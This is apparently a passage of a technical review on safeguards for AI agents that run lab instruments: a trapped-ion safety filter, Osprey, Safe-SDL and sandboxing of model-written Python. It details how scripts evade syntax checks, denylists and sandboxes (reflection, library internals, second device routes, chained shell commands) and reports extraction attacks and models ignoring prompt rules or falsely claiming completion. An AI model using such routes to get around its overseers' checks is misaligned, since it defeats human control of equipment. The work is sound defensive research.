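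Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, had a model write whole programs for a real machine that makes X-ray mirrors by sputtering. Sputtering knocks atoms off a piece of material so that they settle on a surface as a thin film. The machine's control software already had a small recipe language with commands for waiting, looping, moving parts and setting power supplies. The model wrote its recipes in this language and could validate them without using the hardware.

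The tools for accessing the machine are divided into three tiers. Twelve Read tools inspect the machine and its logs, four Recipe tools validate, upload, start and abort recipes, and a single Manual tool sends commands straight to a device. The model's access key covered only Read and Recipe, so it could operate a device only by writing a recipe. The control software rechecks the key's tier on every call. It also runs the model's calls through the same interlocks as commands from the operator's panel, so the designers didn't have to write and maintain a separate set for the model.

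The task was to make a mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. Each pair had to be 6.85 nanometres thick, and Penkov and colleagues allowed an average error of 3%. The first two mirrors were off by about 20%, mainly because carbon built up 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated. After the model received the measurements and corrected its timings, the next two mirrors were off by 2.26% and 0.79%. The recipe for the failed mirrors had passed validation without a warning. The validator has no model of how the film grows, so it can't predict that a valid recipe will make a bad mirror.

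Penkov and colleagues list 16 defects that the runs exposed, some of them in the language itself. The validator didn't check the names of power-supply settings, so a recipe with a wrong name passed and then stalled on the machine. The language reference given to the model described the shutter command with an "open" or "close" argument, but the parser expected a position. Before the real runs, the lead author found that the machine's configuration had the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves swapped, so a recipe could match the description exactly and still open the wrong valve. In another run, the operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine completed every step with an empty holder because no sensor could detect that the glass was missing.

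The results cover four mirrors on one machine. The group planned to use a recipe written by a person as a control but never ran it. The lead author owns the company that sells the control software. Penkov and colleagues say nobody has deliberately tried to break their boundary. Their experiment is good evidence that a model can do useful work in a small language, but it doesn't show whether a model could find a way around the restrictions.

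### Keeping the language small

Yan Wang's original worry that a small language would grow into a general-purpose one still applies, even if the tools take less work to build. The M101 plan already needed a repeat count and a stop condition. *Anka* (Al Mazrouei, 2025) presents a DSL for processing tables of data, with a restricted syntax designed to be easy for models to write correctly. Even so, Anka has IF, FOR EACH, WHILE and TRY, and can read and write files and send data over the network. Its implementation is about 6,400 lines long.

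The file and network commands matter more for safety than the loops. Even a language without loops can leak data if it has a command for sending it. Yan Wang now takes a similar view, and judges a language by its effect surface and the combinations it allows, not by whether it is as powerful as Python in theory. His example is GitHub workflow files, which look like a narrow DSL but can include steps that run shell commands.

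Loops and conditions make it harder to check a plan in advance. If a language allows an unrestricted WHILE, its validator can't always calculate how long a plan will take. The designers can avoid this by requiring an upper limit on every loop. When several users need the same complicated logic, the designers can also put it inside a new primitive, as with the `focus` routine, so that the plan needs no loop. The language then grows mostly through commands that people have written and tested, although each new command adds maintenance work.

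### How well models write an unfamiliar language

A newly invented language is absent from a model's training data, and researchers have reached very different results on how much this matters. In the most direct comparison with Python, the model did better overall in the new language. Al Mazrouei taught Claude 3.5 Haiku a DSL called Anka with a guide of about 100 lines in the prompt, and gave it the same tasks in both languages. Its Anka programs had valid syntax 99.9% of the time, and it solved 95.8% of the tasks in Anka and 91.2% in Python. Most of the gain came from ten tasks that needed three to five steps. It solved all ten in Anka but only six in Python. Its most common mistake in those Python programs was reusing a variable name and losing an earlier result. Anka makes this less likely by requiring a name for the result of every operation. On ten tasks with more complicated logic,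 the model did slightly better in Python.

This is a small study, and Al Mazrouei designed both the language and the tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model, and a newer one might make fewer of these mistakes in Python. The overall scores match an average over only 80 of the 100 tasks. The paper gives no separate result for the other 20, which Al Mazrouei wrote to trigger common errors.

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) reports much worse results with Gleam and MoonBit, two recent languages with little public code. The four models tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, solved between 70% and 97% of the problems in Python, depending on the model and the problem set, but at most about 20% in either new language. Most failures were syntax errors. Including five relevant examples in the prompt helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's score on one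 set of Gleam problems from about 8% to 15%.

Part of the difference from Anka probably comes from the prompts. In the basic test, Giagnorio and colleagues gave the models a description of each problem and the first line of the function, but no guide to the language. Gleam and MoonBit are also general-purpose languages, so models have much more to learn than with a small DSL.

Documentation doesn't help much if the language is awkward. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models full documentation for five languages designed to be difficult, including one in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python, but the best score in any of the difficult languages was 11.2%. Adding three solved examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. A language of plain telescope commands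 would be far easier, but the result still gives designers a reason to use a familiar format such as JSON.

Models may do better when they can use other tools to write the program. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested agents on languages from the same benchmark, but gave them a shell and let them run their code. The agents adapted through metaprogramming, writing programs that generate other programs. Using this approach on an instrument would bring a general-purpose language back into the process, but the designers could permit it in a sandbox with no connection to the device, as long as the device's interpreter accepts only the finished plan.

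The closest evidence to laboratory work comes from LAMMPS, a program that simulates the movement of atoms and has its own input language. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) tested eight models on writing scripts for three simulations. About 74% of the scripts from models released before 2026 passed a syntax check, compared with 91% from the three newer models. But on the hardest task, in which a metal projectile hits a target at two kilometres per second, only one of 80 scripts was fully correct. Models often entered the speed as 2000, its value in metres per second. The script's units were ångströms per picosecond, in which the speed is 20, so the projectile would have travelled a hundred times too fast.

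Holbrook and colleagues then gave two models a validator to use while writing. It checked the syntax, ran the first ten steps of the simulation and came with a guide to common mistakes. Five of the six scripts were correct, including one of the two for the hardest task. The models made few repairs, so the guide may have helped more than the error messages, but six scripts are too few to be sure. The incorrect script made the simulated system 3.3 times too large in each direction. It passed all the automatic checks, so an expert had to find the mistake by reviewing the script.

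## Free code, with the checks placed at the device

Designers can also let the model write any program and check only what the program would do to the hardware. Wang and colleagues built their trapped-ion system this way and describe the agent's freedom to write code as "decoupled" from its authority to execute it.

Placing the checks at the device suits laboratories where the experiments change faster than the equipment. A physicist may want a new sequence of laser pulses every week, and a controlled class or a small language would need a new method or command whenever a sequence didn't fit the existing ones. The lasers and their safe settings change much less often, so the designers can write limits for each device once and apply them to programs written later. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier model-driven experiments on quantum hardware relied on fixed libraries of human-written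 routines, so the model couldn't create new control code.

Limits below the model's code also apply to every program in the same way. The interlocks on the sputtering machine have this advantage, as do the limits in a robot service from Ghent. But device limits don't account for the purpose of an experiment, so a program can stay within all of them and still measure the wrong thing.

### How the trapped-ion system authorizes a program

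The experiment at Duke holds two ions in a vacuum with electric fields and controls them with laser pulses. One is a calcium ion and the other is a charged molecule of calcium, oxygen and hydrogen. A control system called ARTIQ runs the pulses with nanosecond timing. Physicists write ARTIQ programs in Python, and so does the agent, which is based on Claude Opus 4.8.

The agent can reach ARTIQ only through a proxy, a program that receives the agent's tool calls and either passes them on or blocks them. Wang and colleagues call this proxy the safety filter. Behind it, an MCP server provides ARTIQ's functions as tools for submitting experiments, reading results and inspecting logs. The agent's connection to the filter gives it no command shell, and the filter runs under its own account with few privileges.

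The filter forwards a call only if it holds a token for that call. Each token covers one call with exactly specified contents, and the filter uses it up when the call runs. The agent therefore can't get approval for a harmless script and then submit a different one, or use one token for two calls at the same time.

A script the agent has written gets its token automatically if it passes two checks. The syntax-tree check compares the script's imports and function calls with a denylist of ways to reach the host computer. The filter then runs the script in dax.sim, a simulator on a separate computer that replaces each device with a software model. The simulator produces a trace, which records every hardware operation the script would perform and its timing.

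The operators set limits for each device on the frequency, strength and phase of radio signals, output voltages, and digital pulses. If any value in the trace is outside its limits, the filter blocks the whole script. It also blocks scripts that use a device or function with no configured limits, and all scripts if the simulator is unavailable. In these cases it refers the script to a person, who can add the missing limits or issue a token by hand.

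People must also approve actions with irreversible consequences. For example, switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions would release all of them, and the laboratory would have to reload the trap. A human token can permit a set number of repeats and remains valid in later sessions, but the operators can revoke it at any time.

Requiring frequent approvals would defeat the purpose of an agent that can work through the night. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) describe stopping too early or too often as a common failure in long agent runs. They recommend letting the agent vary settings freely within a safe range and requiring human approval only for potentially harmful or irreversible actions. The Duke system divides actions in much the same way.

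Wang and colleagues keep two hazardous devices away from the agent. The filter rejects any script that operates the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap runs on a separate power supply outside ARTIQ's control and would never appear in a trace, so the team gave the agent no connection to it.

### One script at the gate

Suppose the agent is looking for the laser frequency that excites the calcium ion. It adjusts the laser through a radio signal, and its script contains this loop, simplified here:

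```python
for step in range(5):
    self.laser.set(frequency=(78 + step) * MHz, amplitude=0.4)
    self.laser.pulse(20 * us)
    delay(1 * ms)
```

The syntax-tree check finds nothing on the denylist, so the script goes to the simulator. Suppose also that the operators allow frequencies from 75 to 81 megahertz and amplitudes up to 0.5. The trace would contain these settings:

| Time (ms) | Frequency (MHz) | Amplitude | Within limits |
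|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 78 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 1.02 | 79 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 2.04 | 80 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 3.06 | 81 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 4.08 | 82 | 0.4 | No |

The filter rejects the script because of the last row, so the laser doesn't fire even for the four permitted steps. The number 82 appears nowhere in the code, but the simulator produces it by running the loop. A syntax-tree check would have to work out the loop's arithmetic, which becomes very hard when a value passes through several functions.

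The agent changes `78 + step` to `78 + step / 2`, which gives frequencies from 78 to 80 megahertz. Because the script's text has changed, the filter checks and simulates it again. This time it issues a token and forwards the call, and the agent reads the results when ARTIQ finishes.

The filter also stores a hash of the approved script, which is a short code calculated from its text. If the agent submits exactly the same script later, the filter issues a new token without another simulation. This saves time but creates a risk, because the stored approval doesn't expire. If the operators lower the maximum to 79 megahertz, the old script still passes until they delete its approval by hand. Wang and colleagues accepted this because simulating every stored script after each adjustment would take too long. They could probably reduce the risk by calculating each hash from both the script and the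 limits of the devices it uses. A change to one laser's limits would then cancel only the approvals for scripts that use that laser.

### What the agent built

The agent built five calibration programs, which prepare the ions and measure how well the laser controls them. Each stage started with a short request. For the earlier stages, the operators also supplied facts about the equipment, such as the laser alignment and magnetic field strength.

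| Stage | Purpose | Operators' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler cooling | Slow the ions with laser light | None |
| Spectroscopy | Find the frequency that excites the calcium ion | None |
| Sideband cooling | Remove most of the remaining motion along the trap | Collect better data, and make the sequence shorter |
| Rabi flopping | Find how long a pulse must last to switch the ion between two states | None |
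| Ramsey interferometry | Measure how long a quantum combination of the two states survives | None |

The agent needed advice on sideband cooling because its early measurements fluctuated too much. The operators told it to scan across each signal instead of reading a single point, repeat each measurement more times, and use a statistical test of the fit to decide when it had finished. Its first cooling sequence took about 80 milliseconds. When the operators asked for a faster one, the agent replaced the alternating laser pulses with continuous light and cut the time to 19 milliseconds, with similar results. The ions ended up close to the lowest energy of motion that quantum mechanics permits.

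The agent reused these programs in the last two stages, which it completed without advice. It found that a pulse of 4.97 microseconds switches the ion's state, and that a combination of the two states survives for about 0.9 milliseconds. The pulse length matched the laboratory's routine manual results. Wang and colleagues haven't yet compared the agent's programs systematically with the laboratory's hand-written ones, though they plan to.

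The agent's need for help was clearer in a harder task, which was to measure and cancel the magnetic field from the mains electricity. This field varies 60 times a second and disturbs the calcium ion. The agent had to cancel it with a coil driven by a waveform generator that the simulator doesn't cover, so a person had to issue the tokens for the generator. The ion's signal first collapsed after about 0.18 milliseconds without compensation, and lasted about 1.5 milliseconds with it.

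The agent needed repeated advice to reach this result. It first adjusted the overall strength and delay of the cancelling signal until the improvement levelled off. The coil and its amplifier delayed each frequency in the signal by a different amount, so no single delay could cancel them all. The agent kept refining the same two settings and announced several times that it had finished, so the operators had to redirect it. When Wang and colleagues later asked the same model the individual physics questions in separate conversations, it answered them correctly. They conclude that it had the knowledge but failed to recognize when to change its approach, although they have seen this in only one campaign.

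This advice concerned physics and statistics, which the filter doesn't check. An agent can spend a day refining the wrong settings without exceeding any hardware limit.

### Programs that depend on a measurement

A simulator has to supply a result whenever a program measures something. Ions in these experiments glow or stay dark depending on their state, and a detector counts the photons. In the simulator, this count is always zero. Consider a program that reacts to the light:

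```python
if self.counter.read() > 10:          # the ion is glowing
    self.laser.set(frequency=95 * MHz, amplitude=0.4)
```

The simulated ion is always dark, so the simulator never runs the second line, and 95 megahertz doesn't appear in the trace. A real ion might glow, and the program would then set a frequency far above the limit. The syntax-tree check therefore rejects programs that branch directly on a photon count, as this one does.

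The filter could instead simulate both outcomes of each two-way measurement, but each measurement can double the number of paths. Ten measurements can produce 1,024 paths, and twenty can produce 1,048,576. At one second per path, simulating them all would take about 17 minutes and 12 days, respectively.

How fast the number of possible paths grows depends on what the program does after each measurement. Suppose a telescope program reads a cloud sensor before each of 50 exposures and stops at the first cloud. It has 51 paths, one for each place where it can stop and one for a complete run. If the program instead refocuses after a cloudy reading and continues, it has 2<sup>50</sup> paths, which is more than a thousand trillion. A checker could examine the cloudy and clear cases for each exposure separately, 100 in all, but it could miss a problem that only some combinations cause, such as refocusing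 so often that the last exposures run into daylight.

A loop that repeats until a measurement gives the right answer has no fixed number of paths, so the filter couldn't simulate them all no matter how long it ran.

As a result, the agent can't write programs in which a measurement determines the next pulse within the same run. This excludes active reset, where a program measures the ion's state and immediately corrects it if it is wrong, and real-time feed-forward, where the outcome of one measurement sets a later operation. The agent can still adapt between runs. For example, it can scan a fixed set of frequencies, read the results and write a new script around the best frequency. The filter checks the new script before it runs. All five calibration stages worked this way, so the restriction didn't affect them.

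### Testing the filter with hostile scripts

Wang and colleagues tested the filter by attacking it themselves. They used a second installation at the University of Maryland, with working control hardware but no signals from trapped ions. A language model wrote some of the 1,932 test scripts and people wrote the rest. The team compared each result with a prediction. They also ran about 250 further tests on internal parts such as token handling.

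Of the 1,932 scripts, 631 were realistic calibration scripts, and the filter approved all 631. These legitimate controls made up about a third of the set, although *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary by QLab, the Maryland partner, describes the whole set as adversarial. The controls covered the same kinds of cooling and measurement as the agent's own work, so the filter might reject some legitimate scripts in a laboratory that runs different experiments.

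The filter also blocked every intended action beyond a configured limit, whether the test script set the excessive value directly, expressed it in the device's internal units, put it inside a recorded pulse sequence or built it up over a loop. No script could use a token twice, transfer it to another call, or forge or erase the log of decisions.

The word "intended" limits this result to operations that a script openly commands on a device with configured limits. The filter did approve some scripts that evaded its checks in other ways. Wang and colleagues list three gaps that remain open:

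- The syntax-tree check is incomplete, because Python always offers another way to write a forbidden operation.
- The simulator doesn't reproduce every advanced feature of the devices, so a trace can differ from what the hardware does.
- A separate tool can run a submitted file before the filter has reviewed it. The team has left this path open for convenience and plans to close it.

These gaps also limit Wang and colleagues' claim that more expressive code never gives the agent access to more unsafe actions. They argue this because the filter judges only the effects on the hardware. The claim is true if the trace is accurate and every program goes through the filter.

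Operators are responsible for some other approvals. For example, two radio signals might each have an amplitude of 0.4 and a limit of 0.5. If both drive the same laser beam, their combined power may be too high, but the filter can detect this only if somebody has configured a limit for the total. The filter also doesn't recheck settings left over from an earlier program, on the assumption that the filter or an operator approved them then.

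The paper is inconsistent about devices without configured limits. It says in the design description that the filter blocks any script that uses such a device, but in the test summary it says that channels outside the configuration pass. A laboratory that adopts the public software would need to test how the filter treats these devices.

### From a denylist to an allowlist

Wang and colleagues want to replace the denylist in the syntax-tree check with an allowlist, because the evasive scripts used constructs that aren't on the denylist. The allowlist would contain only constructs the rest of the filter can simulate and compare with limits, so an omission would usually be inconvenient rather than dangerous.

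The list shouldn't prevent routine calibration, because the legitimate scripts in the test used none of the indirection that the evasions relied on. But someone would have to maintain the list, and the check would still be incomplete.

*Sandboxed Python Execution*, from the documentation for the quantum-calibration tool QDash, describes an allowlist that limits model-written data-analysis code to numerical and statistical imports. Analysis code can do useful work with these few libraries because the system supplies its data and it only returns numbers or charts. Control code also needs access to devices, so its allowlist is harder to write.

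An allowlist would take away some of the freedom the design was meant to provide. The agent would write in a restricted subset of Python, which begins to resemble a small language. But it could still invent new pulse sequences, because the list would restrict how the code is written, while the device limits would still determine which pulses can run.

### Checking each command as the program runs

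The trace check depends on a good simulator, and Wang and colleagues expect building one to be the main work in moving their design to another control system. Designers without a simulator can check each command just before it reaches the device. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework for large scientific facilities that combines such checks with human review of the agent's plans.

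*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) reports how Osprey worked at the Advanced Light Source in California. This particle accelerator supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. Its control system has over 230,000 channels, which are named values that software can read and in some cases change. A mistake that interrupts the beam can stop dozens of experiments for at least half an hour.

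Osprey's agent produces a complete plan before it uses any tool, and operators can edit or reject the plan. The agent can then write Python for individual steps. Programs that only analyse data run in a read-only mode. At the Advanced Light Source, an operator must approve any program that changes the machine's settings.

In one trial, a user asked the agent to scan the accelerator's insertion devices, which are magnets with an adjustable gap that make the electrons emit X-rays. The agent had to look up the range of each gap over the previous three days, then move each device from its widest gap to its narrowest and back in 30 steps, measuring the beam size after each step. It wrote one program to find the ranges, another to run the scan and a third to plot the results. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, and the scan took about an hour. The beam stayed stable in both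 directions, as the physicists expected.

Moving there and back meant about 60 settings for each device. An operator who had to approve every one would soon stop reading them, so the operator approves the program and software checks the individual settings. According to the *Python Execution Service* page of its documentation, Osprey first screens the program for dangerous constructs. While the program runs, Osprey intercepts each command that would change a channel and blocks any value outside that channel's limits.

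Osprey's limits can also depend on the current state of the machine. Osprey's *Add a Connector* gives the example of a motor that may move between -100 and 100 but by no more than 2 at a time. If the motor is at 0, a command to move to 50 would be within the range but break the step limit. Osprey can read the channel again after an important change to confirm that the device reached the requested value. Facilities can block channels that aren't in the database, and Osprey permits no changes until somebody enables them.

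The check happens while the program runs, so it applies to whichever path the program takes, and a program with twenty two-way measurements doesn't have to be simulated a million times. But a problem in the last step is caught only after the earlier steps have happened. The laser script above would fire at 78, 79, 80 and 81 megahertz before the software blocked 82. That would be harmless for a frequency scan, but a program that stops halfway through moving a set of magnets could leave the beam in poor condition. Run-time checks also wouldn't suit ARTIQ, because pulses timed to the nanosecond leave no time for ordinary software to inspect each one.

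The designers also have to decide what happens after a refusal. Osprey can either raise an error or skip the command with a warning and let the program continue. If it skips the command, the device stays at its previous setting, and the program might record the next measurement as if the setting had changed.

Osprey and the Duke filter differ in how much they leave to the model. No language model takes part in the Duke filter's decisions, so the same script and limits always produce the same result. According to Osprey's *Architecture Overview*, a facility can set each tool to require a person's approval every time, skip approval, or let the model, in this case Claude, decide when to ask. If the model decides, the same faulty judgement could produce a wrong command and stop the model from asking for approval. The numerical limits would still apply, but they wouldn't block a change within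 the limits that an operator would have recognized as a mistake.

Osprey also has to recognize which programs need permission to change settings. According to an older documentation page, *Python Execution*, Osprey searched a program's text for patterns such as `epics.caput(`, a common command for changing a channel, and asked for approval if it found one. The current version still uses pattern detection to reject changes in read-only mode. Like a denylist, this method depends on the designers listing the right patterns.

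### Simulating the experiment itself

A trace shows which commands a program sends, but some dangers come only from their physical effects. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a more ambitious simulation for self-driving laboratories, where an AI system plans experiments and machines carry them out. It calls the difference between a correctly written command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

In one example, an AI planner orders a machine to add all of a catalyst to a chemical reaction at once. The pump can do this safely, so a limit on the pump wouldn't stop it. But a simulation of the chemistry predicts that the reaction will reach 300°C, heating faster than the reactor can cool it. The software rejects the command, and the planner submits a new one that adds the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

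The simulation is part of a procedure called CRUTD, which has six steps despite the five letters:

1. **Create:** The planner requests a change, and the software records the reasons for it.
2. **Read:** The software reserves the equipment, so that no other program can use it, and records its current state.
3. **Undergo:** A simulator runs the whole change from that starting state.
4. **Test:** The software compares the predicted states with the safety limits.
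5. **Do:** The equipment carries out the change while sensors watch for differences from the prediction.
6. **Confirm:** The software checks that the equipment reached the intended state, then releases it.

Starting from the measured state would help with settings left over from earlier programs, which the Duke filter doesn't recheck. If something fails, the procedure stops and reverses the change where possible. *Safe-SDL* takes this idea from databases, where software can cancel an unfinished transaction and restore the old values. Laboratories can't always do the same, since a catalyst, for example, is hard to remove from a solution.

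The proposal also includes a mathematical method for limiting commands during the run, called a control barrier function. The designers define a safety margin *h*, which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The controller then permits only commands that satisfy this condition:

> rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*

The constant γ sets how quickly the equipment may approach the boundary. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so the equipment should never cross into an unsafe state.

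Suppose a solution must stay below 80°C, and the controller can set its rate of heating directly. The margin is 80 minus the temperature, and γ is 0.1 per minute. The solution may then heat up by 2 degrees a minute at 60°C, by 0.2 at 78°C and not at all at 80°C. If the model asks for 5 degrees a minute at 60°C, the controller applies 2. When there are several limits, the controller calculates the command closest to the model's request that satisfies all of them.

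This guarantee depends on an accurate description of the equipment and enough control over it. If the reaction produces its own heat, turning down the heater may not keep the temperature below 80°C. The method also changes commands instead of rejecting them. *Safe-SDL* argues that small corrections preserve a command's scientific purpose, but an experiment about heating rates would give wrong results if the controller changed a command and the model wasn't informed. The software would need to report each correction.

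*Safe-SDL* covers more dangers than the Duke filter, but its evidence is weaker. It relies largely on benchmarks and on systems that other groups built, including Osprey, and doesn't test its complete design the way Wang and colleagues tested theirs. Wang and colleagues cite it among the safety frameworks for chemistry and materials laboratories, and say that the failures those frameworks address don't transfer directly to quantum hardware. They deliberately left the physics of the experiment out of their own check. Limits on voltages and frequencies are simple enough to inspect and test, but a prediction about a new chemical reaction is only as reliable as the model that makes it.

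## Whether code can get around the class, and what prevents it

A controlled class protects a telescope only if model-written code has no other way to move it. The team that built the trapped-ion filter found scripts that evaded its syntax-tree check, and concluded that a forbidden operation can always be written another way in Python. That favours a smaller language or checks at the device, but designers can also limit what a program can reach once it gets past the class.

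Bypasses have five main causes. They call for different remedies, and some of them matter mainly when somebody is attacking.

### Rules that exist only in the prompt

Yan Wang's telescope model sometimes tried to import libraries even though its prompt prohibited it. A rule that exists only in the prompt can therefore fail even without an attacker, and it is weaker still against planted instructions or a malicious user.

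In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such protection depends on the model. They gave an agent a software project with a folder of secrets, such as access keys and confidential documents, and sent it 11 requests meant to extract them. Five were direct requests, and six were written as if they came from someone with authority, such as an administrator dealing with an emergency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two cases and MiniMax M2.5 in eight when only the model's judgement protected the folder. Neither leaked any when software kept the secrets out of the model's reach. Eleven requests is a small sample, but the gap suggests that designers can't assume a new model will be as careful as the one it replaces.

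Better training helps but doesn't remove the problem. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) point out in *Language-Based Agent Control* that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. The remedy is to enforce the rule in code, as the telescope class does.

### Gaps in a denylist

A denylist fails when the language offers a route that the list's writers didn't think of. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* gives the example of a filter that searches for `os`, a module that can start other programs, but misses `subprocess`, which can do the same. NVIDIA warns that filters inside the application are "rarely sufficient and can usually be bypassed".

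Filters that search the text of a command are especially fragile. Zhou and colleagues describe a fault that appeared in March 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which compares shell commands with a list of patterns. When several commands were joined into one, the software compared only the first part with the denylist, so a forbidden command could follow a permitted one. A syntax-tree check avoids this mistake because it examines the whole program, but if it uses a denylist of constructs, that list can still be incomplete.

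An obscure gap matters when instructions have been planted, a user is malicious or the model is working against the boundary, but a model seldom gets through one by honest mistake. The Claude Code fault was more serious because people often join commands together, so a well-meaning model could have got past the list by accident.

The usual remedy is an allowlist of constructs, which the trapped-ion team also wants to adopt.

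### From a permitted object to the rest of the process

Suppose an allowlist permits a program to use only the `telescope` object. In Python, an object is connected to its class and its stored data, and a function is connected to the module that contains it. A running program can inspect and follow these connections. Programmers call this reflection, and debuggers and testing tools depend on it. A program can also use it to get from the `telescope` object to the device driver, or to functions for opening files, even though the allowlist permits neither. The fault lies in what Python connects to the permitted object, since the list itself is complete.

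Python's maintainers gave up on this problem. Early versions of Python included a module called `rexec`, which ran untrusted code with a limited set of functions, and another called Bastion, which hid the internal parts of an object. The maintainers disabled both in version 2.3, released in 2003, because the modules had known security holes that nobody could readily fix. A new kind of class, added to the language shortly before, had given untrusted code more ways to escape the restrictions.

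Later projects come with weaker security claims. RestrictedPython, which grew out of the Zope web framework, compiles a subset of Python and lets designers supply their own checks on what a program may access. According to its documentation, it is not a sandbox. Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for agents that act by writing Python, has a local interpreter that restricts imports and dangerous functions. According to its documentation, no local Python sandbox can be completely secure, and containers or remote machines are recommended for stronger protection.

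These statements are good evidence about attackers, because the maintainers know their software's weak points best. They provide little evidence about honest mistakes, since a model is unlikely to follow a long chain of internal connections by accident. It is more likely to follow a short one. If `point_at` refuses a target, for example, a model trying to be helpful might call the telescope's internal mount object directly, though a syntax-tree check can catch that. To protect against longer chains, the designers need a language without reflection or a process that contains nothing an attacker could use.

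### Libraries that can reach the system

An allowlist of imports usually names whole libraries, and a library often does more than the designers need. They might permit a statistics library so that a program can average a star's brightness, but the same library may also be able to load a table from any file or web address. NVIDIA adds that code can sometimes reach system functions through the internals of its dependencies, which few designers have read.

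This cause matters for every threat model. A program written with no bad intent can overwrite last night's pictures when it saves a chart, and code written in response to a planted instruction can use the loading function to contact a stranger's server. The designers can reduce the risk by supplying only the few functions that programs need instead of the whole library. They can also run the library in a sandbox that has no network access and contains only copies of files.

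External programs pose the same problem more severely. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that once a permitted command starts another program, their guarantee is only as good as the list of permitted commands. A command's name may reveal little about its effects. A build tool, for example, runs code from the project it is building.

### A second route to the device

A class with none of these faults can still fail to protect a device that accepts commands by another route. The Northwestern microscope software takes commands from any program on the same computer. A telescope mount may accept commands through its port, the manufacturer's control program, a handset and a phone app.

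Bypassing the class this way takes no skill, so a model can also do it by mistake. If a model has access to a command shell and gets an error from the class, it may start the manufacturer's program as ordinary troubleshooting. The designers therefore need to list every way the device accepts commands and close all but one. They can reserve the port for a single user account, set a password on the network connection and withhold the shell. An interlock in the device protects against some of the dangers from any route they miss.

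### Putting the class in its own process

The most direct reply to these problems leaves Python as it is and moves the class. One process holds the connection to the telescope and runs the class, and another runs the model's program inside a sandbox. The program still appears to have a `telescope` object, but this is a stand-in that can only send messages. When the program calls `telescope.expose(seconds=300)`, the stand-in sends this:

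```json
{"method": "expose", "arguments": {"seconds": 300}}
```

The process with the real class looks up the method in a fixed table:

```python
operations = {
    "altitude": telescope.altitude,
    "point_at": telescope.point_at,
    "expose": telescope.expose,
}

def handle(message):
    operation = operations.get(message["method"])
    if operation is None:
        raise Refused("Unknown operation. Choose from: "
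                      + ", ".join(operations))
    return operation(**message["arguments"])
```

The program can now use reflection freely, but it can reach only the stand-in and the contents of the sandbox. If it sets `telescope.MAX_EXPOSURE = 9999`, it changes the stand-in, while the real class keeps its limit of 600 seconds. The nightly budget is safe for the same reason. A library that opens files can open only those the designers put in the sandbox.

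The two processes need separate user accounts, and only the account that runs the class should have permission to open the port. Otherwise the model's program could open it too. The messages need a plain data format such as JSON, because some formats for storing objects can make the receiving program run code when it reads them. The class should return pictures as data and limit the size and number of messages it accepts.

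Sending a message takes a small fraction of a second, which makes no difference to a 300-second exposure. The delay would matter for an instrument that needs a response within microseconds, and the designers would then have to put the whole fast sequence inside one method.

NVIDIA recommends putting the sandbox in the user's web browser instead. Its example uses Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in a browser, to run model-written code for drawing charts on the user's machine rather than the company's server. Browsers already isolate web page code from the computer's files. Code in a browser would still have to send its telescope requests to the class, so the two designs can be combined. NVIDIA considers virtual machines too demanding for this purpose, but it has in mind an application with many users, and a laboratory with one telescope can easily run one virtual machine.

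Running the model's code in a separate process from the driver stops it from reaching the driver through connections between Python objects, and limits what a permitted library can do. It does not block other routes to the device. It also relies on the sandbox, the operating system and the code that reads the messages, all of which can contain faults. For honest mistakes and planted instructions, these faults are a small risk compared with running the program in the same process as the driver. But a malicious user or a model trying to get past the boundary may search for them deliberately, so the designers have to install security updates and keep the sandbox small.

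Odersky and colleagues also object that an agent can leak information using only permitted operations. For example, an agent may have good reasons to read a private file and good reasons to contact a model on the internet. The sandbox permits both steps but can't detect that the agent has copied the file into its message to the model.

### A safe subset with its own executor

An ordinary Python interpreter can run anything in the language, so a checker has to predict what a program will do. Designers can instead write an executor that supports only the permitted constructs. It goes through the program's syntax tree, runs each part itself, and stops at any construct it doesn't support. This resembles an interpreter for a small language, but the model can still write Python.

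*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the American bank Capital One. STELP first compares the program's syntax tree with a configuration that lists the permitted grammar, packages, built-in functions and tools. It then executes the program statement by statement and can limit running time and the depth of nested loops. Calls to outside tools go through a proxy, which runs them in isolation. If STELP stops a program, another language model turns the error into advice for the model that wrote the program.

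The researchers tested STELP on 164 harmless solutions to programming problems and 470 altered versions. A language model had inserted one of 12 kinds of weakness into each altered version, and people had checked the results. STELP blocked all 470 altered versions and allowed 98.1% of the harmless programs. CodeShield, a Meta tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns, blocked 68% and allowed 93%. Most of STELP's blocks occurred because the program called a function or imported a package that wasn't on its allowlist, so the results support the case for allowlists.

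The figures might be worse outside this test, for two reasons. Shinde and colleagues configured STELP to give the harmless samples the permissions they needed, and other harmless programs would need different ones. The unsafe samples also illustrated known weaknesses, and nobody had written them to defeat STELP. Some contained programming faults such as endless loops or writing past the end of a list. The test is therefore useful evidence about honest mistakes but weak evidence about attackers. The executor is a Python program, and an attacker would look for faults in it.

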